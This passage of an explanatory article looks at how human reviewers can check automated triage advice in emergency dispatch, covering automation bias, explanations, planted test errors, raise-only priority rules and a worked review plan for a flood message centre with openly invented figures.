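Withholding the advice prevented the extra unnecessary treatments but none of the extra missed treatments. When the AI gave no advice about a condition, clinicians may have assumed the patient didn't have it, although they had all confirmed that missing advice didn't mean this. The effect was much smaller among clinicians who had used decision-support software before, so practice might help. Withholding would probably work less well in a real service, because the researchers used the known diagnoses to decide which estimates to hide.

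A blank field could therefore lead a dispatcher to undertriage. A prompt such as "breathing not confirmed, ask again" might be safer, because it gives her something to do. Such a prompt resembles the descriptive flags in the crisis-line experiment, which people followed less readily than instructions.

Reviewers also need a way to say they are unsure. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) found that people with access to AI advice were less willing to decline to answer, even when the advice was wrong and the researchers paid for accuracy. Reviewers will probably use an "unsure" button more honestly if it appears before the software's label.

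### Explaining the advice

Explanations of automated advice, which are meant to help reviewers spot faulty reasoning, add little on average. *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* (Haag, 2026) combined 33 studies of classification tasks. People given AI advice with an explanation did clearly better than people with no support (Hedges' *g* = 0.52), but only slightly better than people given the advice alone (*g* = 0.09, 95% confidence interval 0.01 to 0.16). If scores follow a bell curve, a typical person with an explanation would do better than about 54% of people with the advice alone. In the most reliable studies, the advantage over advice alone was 0.05, which was not statistically significant.

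Reading 400 explanations at ten seconds each would take more than an hour. Haag found no clear difference between types of explanation, but a newer experiment, *LLM reasoning format shapes radiology accuracy* (Spitzer and colleagues, 2026), found that step-by-step reasoning from a language model helped doctors most, while a list of possible diagnoses made them more likely to follow wrong suggestions.

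Levin and colleagues evaluated TriageGO as a whole, so the value of the explanations it shows nurses remains unknown. Explanations may be most useful to call takers who can check them quickly, for example by clicking on "not breathing" to hear the caller's words.

### Training, planted errors and accountability

General training in AI is not enough, since physicians who had taken a 20-hour course still reasoned less accurately when a language model gave them wrong advice. Seeing a failure may work better. Manzey's students checked far more after their diagnostic aid failed once. In *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, a warning made people less likely to adopt an AI's bias, but the participants were non-experts doing a simulated medical task. A one-hour session on real failures would take 40 staff hours at a centre with 40 dispatchers. It should also include cases where the software's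 advice looked wrong but was correct, or dispatchers may learn to distrust the software.

Planting errors in the live queue, like the fake weapons added to airport X-ray images, tests whether the training has worked. If a reviewer corrects 40 of 50 planted errors, her true correction rate could plausibly be anywhere from 67% to 89%. Reviewing those 50 cases would take her 25 minutes at 30 seconds each. The system has to withdraw each planted case before anyone sends an ambulance.

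It is less certain that planted errors keep emergency reviewers vigilant. People miss fewer targets when targets are common, but planting one error in every 50 cases barely makes errors more common. Any benefit would have to come mainly from the feedback after each test and from knowing that another test could come at any time.

Planted errors can also reveal a gradual rise in automation bias. *Federated artificial intelligence monitoring service (FAMOS)* describes a study that measured how often readers of chest X-rays agreed with AI, using 18 images in each of ten sessions over three months. Rising agreement could reflect growing automation bias or justified trust. If reviewers also accept more of the planted errors, bias is the more likely explanation.

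Reviewers can be held accountable for how they reached a decision, whatever happened to the patient. Studies of this approach with pilots and recruiters had mixed results, and none included dispatchers. Janhonen, Saadeh and colleagues (2025) recommend more accountability but warn that checks which feel like rubber-stamping can tire clinicians. *Smart Lies and Sharp Eyes*, a review of AI in cancer pathology, recommends recording every override for audit. If only overrides need a written reason, however, agreeing with the system takes less effort. A service could instead ask reviewers for one supporting fact in a random tenth of all decisions. At ten seconds each, that would take about seven minutes per 400 cases.

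### Software that can only raise a priority

A raise-only rule lets software raise a case's priority but never lower it. The argument for it is that undertriage usually does more harm than overtriage. In an article about a language model that assigned triage levels, the operations research professional association INFORMS (2026) explains that underestimating a patient's risk can be fatal, while overestimating it may lead only to extra tests.

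The model assigned the correct level to 56% of patients and too low a level to only 2%, so it assigned too high a level to about 42%. If nurses had already set every level correctly, a rule allowing the model to raise levels but not lower them would let it wrongly raise the level for about 42 of every 100 patients.

Raising any patient's priority can delay someone else. Suppose ten patients, A to J, are waiting in order of priority for four ambulances, and each journey takes an hour. The software then moves patient I from ninth place to third.

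| Patient | Wait before the raise | Wait after the raise |
|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 0 minutes each | 0 minutes each |
| D | 0 minutes | 60 minutes |
| E, F, G | 60 minutes each | 60 minutes each |
| H | 60 minutes | 120 minutes |
| I | 120 minutes | 0 minutes |
| J | 120 minutes | 120 minutes |
| Total | 480 minutes | 480 minutes |

The software has not lowered anyone's level, but patients D and H each wait an hour longer. Raising patient I's level was right if I is having a stroke and D has a sprained wrist. But if I only has a migraine and D is having a heart attack, the rule has delayed emergency care, which is the harm it was meant to prevent.

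The Copenhagen cardiac arrest alerts were close to a raise-only system, since dispatchers could use them to send more help but not less. A raise-only rule does not correct existing overtriage, which was the more common error in the US hospital study that *Ongoing Education, Outcomes-Focused Reviews Remain Key to Lasting Gains in Triage Accuracy* reported.

A rule that lets the system raise a call's priority but never lower it takes no review time if the raises happen automatically. When ambulances are scarce, though, someone should approve each raise on a screen that shows who will wait longer because of it.

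### Second readers, audits and limits

If a reviewer disagrees with the software on 12% of 400 cases, a second reader can review those 48 in 24 minutes. Rereading all 400 would take more than three hours. The second reader should not see the software's or the first reviewer's opinion, because she may anchor on one of them.

*Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort* studied four radiologists who reviewed first readings by AI or by other radiologists and could see the first reader's marks. Their odds of overturning a wrong reading were about twice as high when it came from the AI, so people may find a colleague's mistake harder to challenge than a machine's. Sending only disagreements to a second reader also misses any error that the first reviewer shares with the software, a limit that *Evaluating Artificial Intelligence as a First-Pass Reader in Fundus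 Photograph Screening* notes in eye screening.

Random audits can find shared errors if auditors check what happened to the patients, though small samples can easily miss rare emergencies. The results can also help reviewers improve. *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025) argues that research on people working with AI should pay more attention to how they learn. A centre could send each dispatcher five of her own cases every week with the hospital's diagnoses. Reading them might take ten minutes, but someone would also have to obtain the hospital records.

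Limiting the number of cases per reviewer protects the time for each decision. The EDPS describes social media moderators who have only seconds to judge harmful content that software has flagged. If each message takes 30 seconds, a limit of 80 an hour would leave a reviewer 20 minutes for difficult cases and breaks. A centre that wanted to review 400 messages an hour would then need five reviewers. With only three, 160 messages an hour would go unread, so the centre would need to decide in advance what happens to them.

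### A review plan for a flood message centre

Suppose 1,000 messages arrive every hour, 20 of them urgent. As in the earlier flood example, the software flags 66, including 17 of the urgent ones. Six reviewers each spend 50 minutes of every hour reviewing, so the centre has 300 minutes of review time an hour. All the figures in this plan are invented.

| Review | Messages an hour | Time for each | Total time |
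|---|---|---|---|
| Quick, flagged | 66 | 30 seconds | 33 minutes |
| Quick, doubtful | 150 | 30 seconds | 75 minutes |
| Quick, random sample of the rest | 40 | 30 seconds | 20 minutes |
| Quick, planted tests | 4 | 30 seconds | 2 minutes |
| Second quick reading | 46 | 30 seconds | 23 minutes |
| Full | up to 36 | 4 minutes | 144 minutes |
| No individual review | 744 | – | – |

The doubtful group contains messages that scored just below the threshold, were in a language the software handles badly, or came from someone writing for a second time. Reviewers see the flagged, doubtful, random and planted messages mixed together, so they can't infer a message's label from its presence on the screen. They read the original beside any translation and choose "urgent", "not urgent" or "unsure". They see the software's label only after choosing, and may then change their answer. If a reviewer dismisses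 a flagged message, a second reviewer reads it without seeing the first opinion.

Any message that a reviewer marks as urgent or is unsure about gets a full review. A reviewer, bilingual if necessary, phones or texts the sender to confirm the location and the danger. A coordinator then places the case in a queue that shows every household waiting for a boat.

The 744 messages without individual review get an automatic reply asking where the sender is and whether anyone is in danger. If the sender reports danger, the software moves the message into the doubtful group. It can raise a message's priority this way, but it can't close a message or lower a priority that a person has set.

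Suppose the doubtful group includes two of the three urgent messages the software failed to flag, and each reader recognises 90% of urgent messages. If the two readers' mistakes are independent and full reviews go well, the centre would find 18 or 19 of the 20 urgent messages. A single quick review of the flagged messages would find about 15.

If flagged messages wait more than ten minutes, reviewers stop reading the doubtful group, which frees 75 minutes of reviewer time an hour. If the wait reaches 20 minutes, the software sends the highest-scoring messages with a confirmed address straight to the boat dispatcher, marked "not reviewed". The centre calls in more staff and tells the public that it can't read every message. It continues the random sample and planted tests, though at a lower rate, because errors are most likely when everyone is rushed.

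For every message, the system logs the original text, any translation, the software's score and version, each reviewer's first and final answers, the seconds spent and whether the fallback was in force. Rescue teams add what they found. The next day, staff phone a random sample of people who got no boat, because rescue reports cover only the households a team visited.

The centre can count how many errors the review corrected and how many it introduced by comparing the software's labels with the reviewers' first answers, their final answers and the true situation. If reviewers often change a right first answer to a wrong final one, the centre should stop showing them the label. A full day produces 96 planted tests, enough to estimate the overall catch rate to within about six percentage points if it is near 90%. The day's 960 randomly chosen messages would contain only about one urgent message,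 so the centre would need several days' logs to estimate how many people its software and reviewers both miss.
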